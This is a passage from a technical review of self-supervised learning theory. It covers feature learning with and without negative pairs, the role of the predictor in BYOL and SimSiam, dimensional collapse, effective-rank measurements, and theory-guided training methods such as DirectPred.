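All these proofs assume that inputs are sums of a few orthogonal features. In *Dynamics Over Landscape*, Calder and Lee (2025) instead study clustered data without assuming a particular formula for it. They argue that the SimCLR loss alone cannot explain why networks learn good features, because it has infinitely many local minima that map inputs from different classes to the same points.

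Their proof of this considers only changes that move each group of inputs as a whole. Many of these arrangements are not true minima, because separating two inputs that share a point reduces the repulsion between them. The broader conclusion does not depend on this result, since Saunshi and colleagues had already shown that good and bad embeddings can have equal loss.

Calder and Lee then followed the NTK of a finite-width network as it changes during training. They proved that clusters become linearly separable in finite time once the kernel couples inputs within a cluster sufficiently more strongly than inputs in different clusters. The theorem applies to one-dimensional embeddings and a fixed set of augmented views, and it assumes that augmentations connect the data in a specific way. In experiments on synthetic shapes, images, text and differential equations, the quantity that measures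 the kernel condition rose sharply before the clusters separated.

Calder and Lee's analysis does not require sparse features or Gaussian noise, but it assumes that the kernel reaches the required state and does not explain why training would bring it there. Wen and Li instead derive the change in the hidden units from the data and the augmentation.

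## Feature learning in nonlinear networks trained without negative pairs

Once a network can match two views of an input using one feature, a loss that uses only positive pairs does not push it to learn a second. Preventing complete collapse therefore does not ensure that it learns a good set of features. Proofs about nonlinear networks show how training can stop at a poor set, and how training a predictor as well can lead to a better one.

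### Minima without collapse

*Contrasting the landscape of contrastive and non-contrastive learning* (Pokle, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses sparse data like those in Wen and Li's contrastive proof, $x=Mz+\epsilon$, where $z$ determines which features (columns of $M$) an input contains. Two independent random masks, which keep each coordinate with probability $\alpha$, produce the views. Ideally, each unit of a one-layer ReLU encoder would respond to a single feature.

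In the simplest case there is no noise, $M=I$, and each input contains exactly one feature. The loss is

$$2-2\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(WD_1x)^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(WD_2x)\big],$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the masks and every column of $W$ has length 1. If both masks keep feature $j$, and column $j$ of $W$ has no negative entries, both embeddings equal that column and their inner product is 1. Otherwise at least one embedding is zero. Every $W$ with non-negative entries therefore has the same loss, $2-2\alpha^2$, which is the minimum. One example is

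$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has full rank, so the embeddings have not collapsed, but both units respond strongly to both features. InfoNCE would penalise it, because the embeddings of the two inputs have an inner product of 0.96. Pokle and colleagues proved that in this setting the only minima of the contrastive loss are permutation matrices, which assign one feature to each unit.

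In this example, a linear classifier could still recover $z$ from the embeddings at the other minima, which they call bad, by inverting $W$. This becomes difficult when the inputs are noisy and the columns of $W$ are nearly parallel.

### Random and nearly correct starting weights

Pokle and colleagues next examined whether training avoids these minima. They gave the online and target networks separate starting weights and updated each to match the other. For linear networks, let $A$ and $B$ contain the two networks' weights on the true features. If all features are equally common, one step of gradient descent gives

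$$A\leftarrow\lambda A+cB,\qquad B\leftarrow\lambda B+cA,$$

where $\lambda<1$ comes from weight decay and $c$ is proportional to the learning rate. Each step multiplies $A+B$ by $\lambda+c$ and $A-B$ by the smaller factor $\lambda-c$. The difference becomes negligible, and both networks approach a multiple of $A(0)+B(0)$. Suppose a unit starts with weights $(0.3,0.1)$ on two features in one network and $(0.1,0.3)$ in the other. It ends up weighting them equally in both, so training has erased what little specialisation there was.

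If the features occurred with unequal frequencies, $c$ would differ between them, and every unit would gain most on the most common one. The units would still not specialise in different features.

Pokle and colleagues simulated nonlinear networks with 50-dimensional inputs and ten features. Their measure of how well a network learned a feature was the cosine between the feature and the closest unit's weights. The table gives this cosine for the worst-learned feature. The rows come from experiments with somewhat different settings, so small differences between them mean little.

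| Loss | Starting weights | Predictor | Cosine for the worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Random | None | 0.88 |
| Positive pairs only | Random | None | 0.52 |
| Positive pairs only | Random | Linear | 0.47 |
| Positive pairs only | Near the features | None | Fell during training |
| Positive pairs only | Near the features | Linear | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.87 |
| Positive pairs only, encoder weights rescaled every step | Near the features | None | Rose from about 0.62 to 0.85 |

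In the second row, the median feature had a cosine of 0.83, so the network learned most features and missed some. According to the paper's overview, SimSiam and BYOL with a predictor tend to come close to the true features. The experiments support this only when training also starts near those features.

A predictor is not always necessary when the weights start close to their correct values. Pokle and colleagues proved that alternating training of two ReLU networks recovers the features without one if every weight starts within $1/(10d)$ of its correct value, where $d$ is the number of features, and each step rescales every unit's weights to length 1. *Understanding Representation Learnability of Nonlinear Self-Supervised Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for two sigmoid units trained with weight decay. The units end with opposite weights on one feature and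 equal weights on the other, so together they represent both. But the weight on the first feature must start between 3.1 and 3.9 in size, the range where it also ends.

### A strong and a weak feature

*The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Wen and Li, 2022) proved that a randomly initialized network can learn two features if a predictor trains with it. Each input consists of patches. A few patches contain either a strong feature $v_1$ of magnitude $\alpha_1$ or a weak feature $v_2$ of magnitude $\alpha_2$, and the rest contain independent noise. Augmentation sends a random half of the patches to each view, so only the features are correlated between views, as in feature decoupling.

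The encoder has two neurons, which apply a cubic activation to every patch and add the results:

$$f_j(X)=\sum_p(w_j\cdot X_p)^3,\qquad j=1,2.$$

The predictor is a $2\times2$ matrix that starts as the identity. Its diagonal entries stay at 1 and only the off-diagonal entries train, so its outputs are

$$F_1=f_1+E_{12}f_2,\qquad F_2=f_2+E_{21}f_1.$$

The target branch uses $f_1$ and $f_2$ directly, with a stop-gradient. Batch normalisation then gives each output mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch, so minimising the squared distance between the branches maximises the correlation between $F_j$ on one view and $f_j$ on the other.

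A constant output cannot have variance 1, so normalisation rules out complete collapse. Dimensional collapse is still possible because both neurons can learn the same feature.

### Without a trainable predictor

Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be one neuron's weights on the two features, and $n$ the variance of the noise in its output. With the predictor fixed at the identity, differentiating the correlation gives

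$$\dot b_\ell=k\,n\,\alpha_\ell^6\,b_\ell^5,\qquad \ell=1,2,$$

where $k>0$ is the same for both features. The factor $n$ appears because the loss rewards only the removal of noise. A neuron that responds to $v_1$, to $v_2$ or to any mixture of them, without noise, reaches the same minimum.

The speed of learning, however, differs greatly. If $\alpha_1=2\alpha_2$ and the starting weights are equal, the weight on $v_1$ initially grows $2^6=64$ times as fast as the weight on $v_2$. Solving the equation shows that the weight on $v_2$ can dominate only if it starts more than $2^{3/2}\approx2.8$ times as large as the weight on $v_1$.

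Wen and Li proved that if the number of neurons is small compared with $\alpha_1/\alpha_2$, all neurons learn only $v_1$. The correlation between any two neurons then has absolute value at least $1-O(1/\sqrt d)$, where $d$ is the patch dimension, even though the loss reaches its global minimum.

The limit on the number of neurons matters because, with Gaussian starting weights and $\alpha_1=2\alpha_2$, about 22% of neurons meet the 2.8-fold condition by chance, so a layer of 2,048 would contain about 440 that learn $v_2$. Wen and Li also found extremely correlated projector outputs in real networks trained without a predictor. In wide layers, something the model omits, such as earlier layers that all the outputs share, may partly cause this correlation.

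A related experiment produced the same kind of collapse. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism*, trained a symmetric network on CIFAR-10 with no predictor, but subtracted the average embedding before comparing views. For embeddings of length 1, subtracting the average adds a reward for variance to the loss. The network avoided complete collapse, but it used fewer dimensions than SimSiam and was less accurate. Points spread around a circle have as much variance as points spread over a sphere, so a reward for total variance does not favour additional dimensions.

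### Substitution and acceleration

With a trainable predictor, Wen and Li divide training into four phases. In the first, one neuron (neuron 1) learns $v_1$, while the other hardly changes and the predictor stays close to the identity. Because the growth equation has a fifth power, the learning time is proportional to $b_1(0)^{-4}$, so a neuron that starts with twice the weight on $v_1$ learns it in one-sixteenth of the time.

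The second phase produces the substitution effect. $F_2$ could match its target better if neuron 2 learned $v_1$, but the predictor can achieve the same by adding neuron 1's response to $F_2$. If neuron 1's weight on $v_1$ is about 1 and neuron 2's is $b_1$, the covariance between $F_2$ and its target has these derivatives, up to a common factor:

$$\text{for }E_{21}:\ \alpha_1^6b_1^3,\qquad\text{for }b_1:\ 3\alpha_1^6b_1^5.$$

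At $b_1=0.1$, the first is 33 times as large. The proof gives the predictor a lower learning rate than the encoder, but $b_1$ starts near $1/\sqrt d$, so for large $d$ the difference in gradients outweighs the lower learning rate. $E_{21}$ grows until neuron 1's contribution dominates $F_2$ on inputs that contain $v_1$. $E_{12}$ stays small because neuron 1 already matches its target well, so the predictor is asymmetric.

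The third phase brings the acceleration effect. Let $s$ be the variance that neuron 1's response to $v_1$ adds to $F_2$. Once this contribution is much larger than neuron 2's own response to $v_1$, the weights of neuron 2 follow approximately

$$\dot b_1=k\,n\,\alpha_1^6\,b_1^5,\qquad \dot b_2=k\,(n+s)\,\alpha_2^6\,b_2^5.$$

Only the weak feature gains the extra factor. In the example with $\alpha_1=2\alpha_2$, substitution that makes $s=100n$ speeds up $v_2$ by a factor of 101 relative to $v_1$, more than offsetting its 64-fold disadvantage. The approximation leaves out a term that is small at first but pulls the weight on $v_1$ back towards zero as $b_2$ grows.

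In the last phase, neuron 2 responds almost only to $v_2$. Its target then contains no $v_1$, so neuron 1's contribution to $F_2$ worsens the match. The predictor's off-diagonal entries shrink again, and it returns to the identity. Wen and Li proved that the two neurons end with a correlation of at most $O(1/\sqrt d)$.

### The parts played by normalisation and stop-gradient

Normalisation produces the factor $n+s$. $F_2$ already consists mostly of $v_1$, so more $v_1$ from neuron 2 would largely rescale it, and normalisation cancels that rescaling. Adding $v_2$ changes the output's composition, which can improve the correlation. If training maximised the covariance without normalisation, the growth rates would be proportional to $\alpha_\ell^6b_\ell^5$ whatever the predictor contributed, and $v_1$ would again outgrow $v_2$.

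Stop-gradient keeps the predictor from pushing neuron 2 to learn the strong feature $v_1$. Without it, gradients would also pass through the target $f_2$ and train neuron 2 to resemble $F_2$, which contains a large amount of $v_1$ from neuron 1.

The proof depends on batch normalisation, which normalises each output separately. BYOL and SimSiam instead divide each embedding by its length, which couples the outputs. Wen and Li expect a similar mechanism with this normalisation, but their proof does not cover it, and the two kinds of normalisation performed differently in their experiments.

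The type of normalisation may also help explain why Pokle and colleagues found that a linear predictor failed when training started from random weights. Their networks had no batch normalisation after the predictor. The networks also had a different activation, and their inputs could contain several features at once, so the experiments do not isolate the cause.

### Two accounts of the predictor

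In the linear model of Tian and colleagues, the predictor keeps modes from collapsing and is still needed at the end of training because the augmentation noise remains. In Wen and Li's model, the predictor spreads learning across features by coupling neurons, and it is no longer needed once both features are learned.

Part of the difference comes from normalisation, which only Wen and Li's model includes. In the linear theory of Halvagal and colleagues, weak modes also grow faster than strong ones under a cosine loss. This resembles the acceleration effect, even though their predictor is symmetric.

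Wen and Li object that eigenvector alignment cannot explain what the predictor does, since the identity matrix is aligned with every correlation matrix, yet a predictor fixed at the identity gives much worse features. This is a good argument against explaining success by alignment alone, but a weaker one against the mode equations, which describe growth during training and also predict that a fixed identity predictor fails.

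### What trained predictors look like

Wen and Li trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. A linear predictor that started as the identity, with only its off-diagonal entries trainable, gave about the same accuracy as a randomly initialised linear predictor or the usual two-layer one. The off-diagonal entries consistently grew and then shrank, as the theory predicts, but returned to zero in only some experiments.

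These predictors were strongly asymmetric early in training and stayed so on the two CIFAR datasets. Tian and colleagues had seen a predictor become nearly symmetric on STL-10, so whether a predictor ends up symmetric seems to depend on the data. The table gives the accuracies from their test of a linear predictor forced to be symmetric.

| Training on STL-10 | Symmetric predictor (%) | Unrestricted predictor (%) |
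|---|---|---|
| With EMA target | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| Without EMA target | 36.6 | 72.9 |

Wen and Li's proof concerns training without an EMA target, and results in that setting, including on ImageNet, support the importance of asymmetry. SimSiam's ImageNet accuracy was no better than chance with a symmetric linear predictor but reached 68.1% with an unrestricted one. Symmetry did no harm when training used an EMA target. Tian and colleagues also report that a symmetric predictor can work without EMA if its learning rate is higher, so asymmetry is not the only way to avoid the failure.

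Other measurements partly support the predictor's return to the identity. In *The Edge of Orthogonality*, Richemond, Tam and colleagues (2023) trained BYOL with a linear predictor on ImageNet. The predictor's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, generally rose throughout training. They argue that the best linear predictor is close to an orthogonal projection onto a growing subspace and finally becomes the identity.

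The argument that the predictor is a projection has a gap. The projection in the derivation acts on the list of outputs for a batch, but the predictor acts on the coordinates of an embedding. Its eigenvalues can therefore differ from 0 and 1. In the linear model, the predictor needs a factor of 0.91 in directions where the augmentation noise has variance 0.1, and a factor of 0.5 where the variance is 1. The proof that the predictor reaches the identity also assumes that the difference between the two views' embeddings vanishes. The measured rise in rank does not depend on either argument, but it shows only that the predictor uses more directions over time.

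Zhuo and colleagues found that in BYOL and SimSiam trained on CIFAR-10, the embedding correlation matrices before and after the predictor had closely aligned eigenvectors, as the linear account predicts. But unlike an identity predictor, the learned predictor strengthened directions with large eigenvalues relative to those with small ones, so its output had a lower effective rank than the target throughout training. Shrinkage that depends on noise could produce this pattern if the weak directions are also noisier.

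The clearest exception to the predictor's return to the identity comes from graph models. *Link Prediction with Non-Contrastive Learning* (Shiao, Guo and colleagues, 2022) looked for this return in BGRL, a version of BYOL that learns embeddings for the nodes of a graph, and reported that the trained predictor was usually significantly different from the identity. This is not a direct test of Wen and Li's theorem, because BGRL's predictor is typically nonlinear and does not start as the identity. But it shows that BYOL-style training can avoid collapse without ending at an identity predictor. Substitution and acceleration could still have occurred earlier in training, since both take place while the predictor is far from its final state.

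## Measurements of rank, spectra and kernels in deep networks

Several of the patterns found in the solved models also appear in the spectrum of a deep network's embeddings when it is recorded during training. But a matching pattern can have more than one cause, and a spectrum that shows no sign of collapse does not guarantee useful features.

### Steps in ResNet-50

Simon and colleagues looked for stepwise learning in a ResNet-50 with a nonlinear projector. They trained it on STL-10, a set of small, mostly unlabelled photographs, and multiplied all the starting weights by roughly 0.1 to approximate the small starting weights they assume in their theory. With Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg, the loss fell in clear steps, and at each step one more eigenvalue of the embeddings rose from near zero. They changed the Barlow Twins loss to resemble the one they had solved, but left the SimCLR and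 VICReg losses unchanged. The smaller starting weights slowed training and lowered accuracy by a few percentage points.

With ordinary starting weights and learning rates, the steps were less distinct. At any time, the eigenvalues formed two groups, one that had grown and one that had not, with few in between. Eigenvalues moved from the lower group to the upper one during training, and under Barlow Twins and VICReg they seemed to move a few at a time. SimCLR had the clearest steps, visible even in its loss curve, which surprised Simon and colleagues. Many eigenvalues were still in the lower group late in training.

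The two groups of eigenvalues are good evidence that each dimension grows along an S-shaped curve, since an eigenvalue on such a curve spends little time at intermediate values. They are weaker evidence for the kernel model's explanation that the loss causes the steps. Deep linear networks trained on labeled data, starting from small weights, also learn in steps, but because they are deep. A ResNet-50 is deep too, so either the loss or the depth could cause its steps. Training it on labeled data, starting from equally small weights, would help distinguish the two causes.

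The hidden layers also changed in steps, at the same times as the embeddings. A fixed kernel cannot account for these steps, so they are a sign of feature learning. Simon and colleagues suspect that stepwise learning follows from much weaker assumptions than a fixed kernel. Their loss does not change if every embedding changes sign, so zero is a balance point between two equally good solutions, and a network that starts near zero takes a long time to leave it.

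One group did not immediately see eigenvalues grow in steps in BYOL, but Halvagal and colleagues saw them grow one after another in a ResNet-18 with BYOL's cosine loss and nonlinear predictor. Whether the steps appear in BYOL therefore probably depends on the settings.

### The kernel before and after training

Simon and colleagues tested whether networks learn the functions that the theory predicts, which cannot be determined from steps in the spectrum. They trained ResNet-50s with 50-dimensional embeddings and compared the learned embeddings with those given by the kernel formula on 1,000 pairs of views. They treated each embedding as a 50-dimensional space of functions and measured the average share of one space that lies within the other. Identical spaces score 1, and random ones score about 0.025.

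The NTK at initialisation gave poor predictions, though better than chance. We would expect this if the kernel changes substantially during training, as earlier studies of ResNets had found. Simon and colleagues then put the trained network's NTK into the same formula.

| Embedding computed from the trained NTK | Barlow Twins | SimCLR | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.615 | 0.517 | 0.592 |
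| Top eigenvectors, ignoring which views form pairs | 0.510 | 0.450 | 0.481 |

The full formula accounts for a little over half of the learned space. Simon and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the limited sample. The second row shows that most of the agreement comes from the trained kernel itself. Information about the pairs, which makes the theory self-supervised, adds only 0.07 to 0.11.

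The trained kernel describes the embeddings only after training, because computing it requires the trained weights, which are enough to compute the embeddings directly. Some of the agreement also follows from the architecture. If the network ends in a linear layer, $f(x)=Vh(x)$, the derivatives with respect to $V$ contribute the term $h(x)^\top h(x')$ to the kernel. The embeddings are linear combinations of the same hidden features $h$, so the kernel tends to overlap with the embeddings. Predicting the embeddings in advance would require a theory of how training changes the kernel.

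The same measure also showed, without relying on any theory, that the three methods learn partly similar embeddings. The overlap was 0.50 between Barlow Twins and each of the other two, and 0.41 between SimCLR and VICReg.

### Eigenvectors in BYOL

Tian and colleagues tested the alignment that their linear model predicts by training BYOL with a ResNet-18 and a linear predictor $W_p$ on STL-10 for 100 epochs. For each eigenvector $u$ of the embedding correlation matrix $F$, they measured the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $W_pu$. The cosine equals 1 when $u$ is also an eigenvector of $W_p$ with a positive eigenvalue.

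The eigenvectors gradually aligned, whether or not Tian and colleagues forced the predictor to be symmetric. Without that constraint, the predictor's negative eigenvalues shrank towards zero. Some eigenvalues of $F$ grew during training while others shrank towards zero, as the mode equations predict.

If several predictor eigenvalues are nearly equal, the predictor multiplies every mixture of their eigenvectors by about the same factor, so all these mixtures have a cosine close to 1. The cosine can therefore be high when the predictor acts on the right subspace but does not match individual eigenvectors.

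The growing and shrinking eigenvalues also do not test the threshold below which a mode collapses. A test would have to compare each mode's initial strength with whether it survives, which is difficult because the eigenvectors are still rotating early in training. The experiment also used normalised embeddings, while the threshold comes from a model with squared error. The alignment is better supported, since Zhuo and colleagues found it in both BYOL and SimSiam on CIFAR-10.

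### Partial collapse in small networks

In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) trained SimSiam with several backbones on ImageNet and measured the accuracy of linear classifiers. They found that collapse can be gradual, even with stop-gradient and a predictor. Chen and He's experiments had suggested that SimSiam either collapses completely or not at all.

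| Backbone | Output dimension | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 11.7 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | 21.8 | 16.8 |
| 50 layers, same blocks as ResNet-18 | 512 | 31.9 | 17.5 |
| 26 layers, same blocks as ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 16.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 25.6 | 68.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that width matters more than depth or the number of parameters, but the large jump in accuracy coincides with the change in output dimension. When they doubled the width of the 26-layer network but kept its output at 2,048 dimensions, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points.

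ResNet-18 was also trained on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, always for 500,000 steps. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier peaked at 5% of the data and then fell; for ResNet-34, it peaked at 10%. ResNet-18's features did not collapse with 1% of the data. From 5% upwards, about 80 of the features' 512 singular values fell to zero, and about 300 became smaller as the dataset grew. This was not ordinary overfitting, because the loss was almost the same on training images and new images whenever the network trained on at least 10% of the data.

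A low loss can mean either good features or missing dimensions, because collapsed embeddings are easier to predict. To separate these cases, Li and colleagues measured how quickly the cumulative sum of the singular values approaches its total. Their score runs from about 0.5 for a flat spectrum to 1 when a single direction remains. Across 22 ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 models trained with SimSiam, the loss alone explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, the collapse score alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 95%. The 95% measures the fit to these models, not the accuracy of predictions for new ones.

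Li and colleagues also split ImageNet into 100 parts and trained on one part at a time, without returning to earlier ones. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 44.5% for ResNet-18 and from 16.8% to 45.0% for ResNet-34, and the small singular values grew instead of vanishing. For ResNet-50, which had not collapsed, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 55.9%. The architecture, loss and number of steps stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the amount of data a small network must fit at once contributes to the collapse.

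BYOL did not collapse with ResNet-18, which Li and colleagues attribute to its EMA target. The linear theories disagree about the effect of the EMA. In the model of De Melo Costa and colleagues, its speed does not affect which modes survive, but in simulations by Ponce and colleagues, EMA training avoided collapse more often than stop-gradient alone.

### Whether a solved model predicts it

Li and colleagues point out that the linear model of Tian and colleagues makes no predictions about network capacity or the complexity of the data. Capacity could enter the model indirectly, because a small network may remove less of the augmentation noise from its features, and in the mode equations more noise raises the threshold for a mode to survive. But the noise level is an input to those equations, so they can't be used to predict how it depends on the number of layers or images.

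The minimal model of Yao and colleagues comes closer. If limited capacity makes some samples impossible to match consistently, classes can merge along some directions and stay apart along others, much as ResNet-18 lost only some of its dimensions. But the theorist again chooses the share of such samples, so the model could not have predicted a peak at 5% of ImageNet.

In the linear JEPA of Littwin and colleagues, each added layer further weakens noisy features. This fits the finding that ResNet-34 collapsed more than ResNet-18, but ResNet-50 has even more layers and did not collapse, so depth cannot be the whole explanation.

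The self-distillation model in *PEIRA* is more general because it allows nonlinear encoders. A feature can persist only if its correlation between the two views is at least $2\sqrt\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength (at $\lambda=0.01$, the threshold is 0.2). Any number of the leading features can survive, including none, so the analysis permits partial collapse. But it assumes that the encoders can represent any function with finite variance, so it does not cover a network that is too small for its data. None of these models predicts the result of Li and colleagues from the network and the dataset.

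### Effective rank during training

Effective rank has no typical trajectory during training. On satellite images, *Far from the Crowd* (2026) reports slow growth for MoCo v2, a contrastive method, and large fluctuations for a model that reconstructs masked images. In *R2R2* (2026), effective rank fell steadily for a self-predictive reinforcement-learning agent that controlled a simulated humanoid and made 20 training updates per environment step. Tang and colleagues derived that rank stays constant with an optimal predictor, but this result holds only for infinitely small training updates.

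Rank is also a poor guide for comparing methods. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained a small vision transformer on STL-10 with different combinations of losses. One loss matched two views of an image, either by squared error or contrastively. A second predicted masked patches, as in I-JEPA. A regulariser, either SIGReg or the variance and covariance terms of VICReg, kept the 256-dimensional embeddings spread out.

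| Matching loss | Masked prediction | Regulariser | Effective rank | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | No | None | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Contrastive | No | None | 166.0 | 41.8 |
| None | Yes | None | 15.9 | 42.1 |
| Squared error | Yes | None | 164.5 | 38.7 |
| Squared error | Yes | SIGReg | 9.4 | 49.2 |
| Contrastive | Yes | SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0 |
| Contrastive | Yes | VICReg terms | 248.4 | 51.1 |

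A network with an effective rank of 9.4 was more accurate than one with 166.0, and the most accurate network in the comparison had less than half the rank of the one that filled nearly every dimension. Part of this mismatch between rank and accuracy may arise because rank was measured at the projector's output and accuracy at the backbone's, and the two outputs can differ greatly in rank.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues present the run in the fourth row as a demonstration of collapse without a regulariser and describe its rank as low, but their table gives 164.5, one of the highest values. Unless the description or the value is corrected, the run is not evidence for their theorem that a constant encoder minimises this loss, although the theorem does not depend on the run.

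Their rank curves suggest that adding a regulariser does not by itself keep the rank high. With squared error and SIGReg, the rank settled at a low value, which they attribute to the matching loss being stronger than the regulariser. When they removed stop-gradient from the contrastive version with SIGReg, the network partly collapsed early in training, then recovered and reached 55.9% accuracy. A measurement taken during the early collapse would therefore have been misleading about the outcome.

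Representations can also collapse locally while their overall rank stays high. *LDReg* (Huang, Campello and colleagues, 2024) estimated the dimension around each image from the distances to its nearest neighbours in the backbone's output. On ImageNet, BYOL had a higher effective rank than SimCLR (584 against 470) but a lower local dimension (15.9 against 18.8). Embeddings can have a high rank and a low local dimension if they lie on a low-dimensional surface that curves through many dimensions. Local dimension does not reliably rank methods by accuracy either. Among the vision transformers in the paper, a masked autoencoder had nearly twice the local dimension of SimCLR but was 16 points less accurate.

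### Rising rank while features get worse

Rank might be more informative within a single training run, because the method and architecture stay the same. Kakati (2026) tested this in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, using synthetic images generated from three known factors. Two views of an image shared all three factors and differed only in random graininess. Kakati trained small vision transformers with a reduced version of LeJEPA and regularly measured how well a linear model could recover the factors from the backbone's features.

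In nine of ten runs, recovery of the three factors improved, then dropped abruptly and never returned to its peak, while the loss kept falling. In all 13 runs with such a drop, the effective rank was higher at the end than before the drop. After subtracting the mean, this was true in 11 of them. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest effective rank was no better than taking the last one. In the median run, either choice lowered the average $R^2$ for the three factors by 0.21 compared with the best checkpoint.

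Nearly all the encoders that declined lost the same combination of the factors and kept the others readable. Losing one direction from a flat spectrum lowers the effective rank by only one, so growth elsewhere in the spectrum can easily hide the loss. The solved stepwise model would not have predicted the decline, because in that model a learned direction stays learned. No run declined when the two views shared the shape factors only partly, but Kakati could not establish the cause. The experiments used one image generator and small networks, so they do not show how common the problem is with photographs.

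Other experiments also suggest that effective rank can fail to track representation quality. Kakati cites an I-JEPA run in which effective rank peaked early and accuracy was highest far from that peak. *FinRegimeBench* (2026) trained five encoders on financial market data. In all five, agreement between embedding clusters and reference labels fell noticeably at some point without effective rank dropping by more than 5%. Its experiments support using effective rank to discard collapsed models but not to decide when to stop training.

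### What a spectrum leaves out

If the spectrum shows that embeddings span only $r$ dimensions, a linear model trained on them cannot recover more than $r$ independent quantities, however many labels it has. Low rank is therefore a problem if later tasks need more than $r$. High rank does not guarantee that the embeddings will be useful for those tasks, because the spectrum shows how much the embeddings vary in each direction but not what that variation represents.

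Suppose two encoders each produce ten uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first, one coordinate is $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats, and the other nine are noise. In the second, all ten are noise. Both have a flat spectrum and an effective rank of 10, but a linear classifier can reach 100% accuracy with the first and only 50% with the second. If we keep only the informative coordinate of the first encoder, the effective rank falls to 1, but the classifier can still reach 100% accuracy.

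Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, measured variation only in the direction that matters for a given pair of classes. If the class means are a distance $d$ apart, $u$ is the unit vector from one to the other and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within one class, their measure is

$$\tilde V=\frac{u^\top\Sigma u}{d^2}.$$

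For the first encoder in the example, $\tilde V=0$. A measure that sums the variance of both classes in all directions and divides by $d^2$ gives $18/4=4.5$, which wrongly suggests that the classes overlap heavily.

Luthra and colleagues found that $\tilde V$ falls sharply during self-supervised pretraining with many different losses, even when the total variance within classes stays large. They also proved bounds on the error of classifiers trained with a few labelled examples per class, in which $\tilde V$ is the leading term. Variation within classes shrinks most in the directions where it would cause classification errors, which an ordinary spectrum cannot show because it contains no class information. Computing $\tilde V$ requires labels, so it cannot replace effective rank for monitoring training on unlabelled data.

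## Experiments that change training as the theories advise

Several theorists turned their analyses into new training methods. These methods test a theory more directly than measurements do, because the researcher deliberately changes one ingredient of training. The strength of this evidence depends on what else changed and whether anyone measured the proposed cause.

### A predictor computed from the embeddings

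In the linear model of Tian and colleagues, a trained predictor can fail in two ways. Its eigenvectors may not align with those of the embedding correlation matrix $F$, or its eigenvalues may start too low for the modes to survive. Their method DirectPred avoids both problems by computing the predictor instead of training it. At each step it does the following:

1. Update a running estimate of the correlation matrix, $\hat F\leftarrow\rho\hat F+(1-\rho)\,\mathbb E[zz^\top]$, where the average is over the batch.
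2. Find the eigenvectors $u_j$ and eigenvalues $s_j$ of $\hat F$.
3. Set $W_p=\sum_jp_ju_ju_j^\top$ with $p_j=\sqrt{s_j}+\epsilon\max_is_i$.

The square root comes from the balance relation, which makes $s$ proportional to $p^2$ once weight decay has erased the effect of the starting weights. The $\epsilon$ term helps weak modes somewhat. The table shows linear-classifier accuracy on ImageNet for BYOL with each of three predictors.

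| Predictor | 60 epochs (%) | 300 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained | 59.4 | 69.9 |
| Linear, DirectPred | 64.4 | 72.4 |
| Two nonlinear layers, trained (default) | 64.7 | 72.5 |

DirectPred's predictor is also linear, so its advantage over the trained linear predictor cannot come from greater expressiveness. Gradient descent must either reach worse predictor matrices or reach good ones too late. After 100 epochs, the advantage was 2.8 points on STL-10 but only 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

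Tian and colleagues tested the theory more sharply by replacing $\sqrt{s_j}$ in the rule with $\sqrt{\max(s_j-c,0)}$. A positive $c$ sets the predictor eigenvalue of every weak mode to zero, and in the mode equations such a mode cannot grow. Accuracy became very poor, while a small negative $c$ did little harm. When they let gradient descent update the predictor on every other step, accuracy with a positive $c$ recovered to about 75%. The growth of weak modes explains this pattern, while a general benefit of computing the predictor would not.

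### An optimal predictor that works badly

Tang and colleagues proved that in a linear model an optimal predictor prevents any loss of rank. When Tian and colleagues used the regularised least-squares solution as BYOL's predictor at every step, accuracy on STL-10 was 40.7% with an EMA target and 39.5% without one. A linear predictor trained by gradient descent reached 74% to 75%.

The two results are compatible because, under the theorem, the encoder's singular values stay constant, so no weak dimension can grow. With isotropic data and noise variance $\sigma^2=0.5$, the optimal predictor multiplies every mode by $1/(1+\sigma^2)=0.67$, which makes the growth term $2ps[1-(1+\sigma^2)p]$ zero. For a weak mode with $s=0.04$, DirectPred would set $p=0.2$, and the growth term would be 0.011. The cosine-loss equation of Halvagal and colleagues also gives no growth when all the predictor eigenvalues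 are equal. With unequal noise, the encoder can still rotate towards more predictable inputs, as in Tang and colleagues' model, but it cannot strengthen one dimension relative to another.

The experiment does not test the theorem, though, because it used a nonlinear network, finite steps, weight decay and an estimated predictor, and its reported result is an accuracy rather than a spectrum. An accuracy of 41% on ten classes rules out complete collapse but not dimensional collapse.

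A symmetric linear predictor without an EMA target reached only 36.6% accuracy on STL-10. Tian and colleagues attribute this failure to misalignment, which a stronger encoder helps to prevent. They therefore applied weight decay only to the predictor, so that the encoder would outgrow it, a remedy that few other explanations would have suggested. Accuracy rose to 71.1%, compared with 43.0% when they used no weight decay at all.

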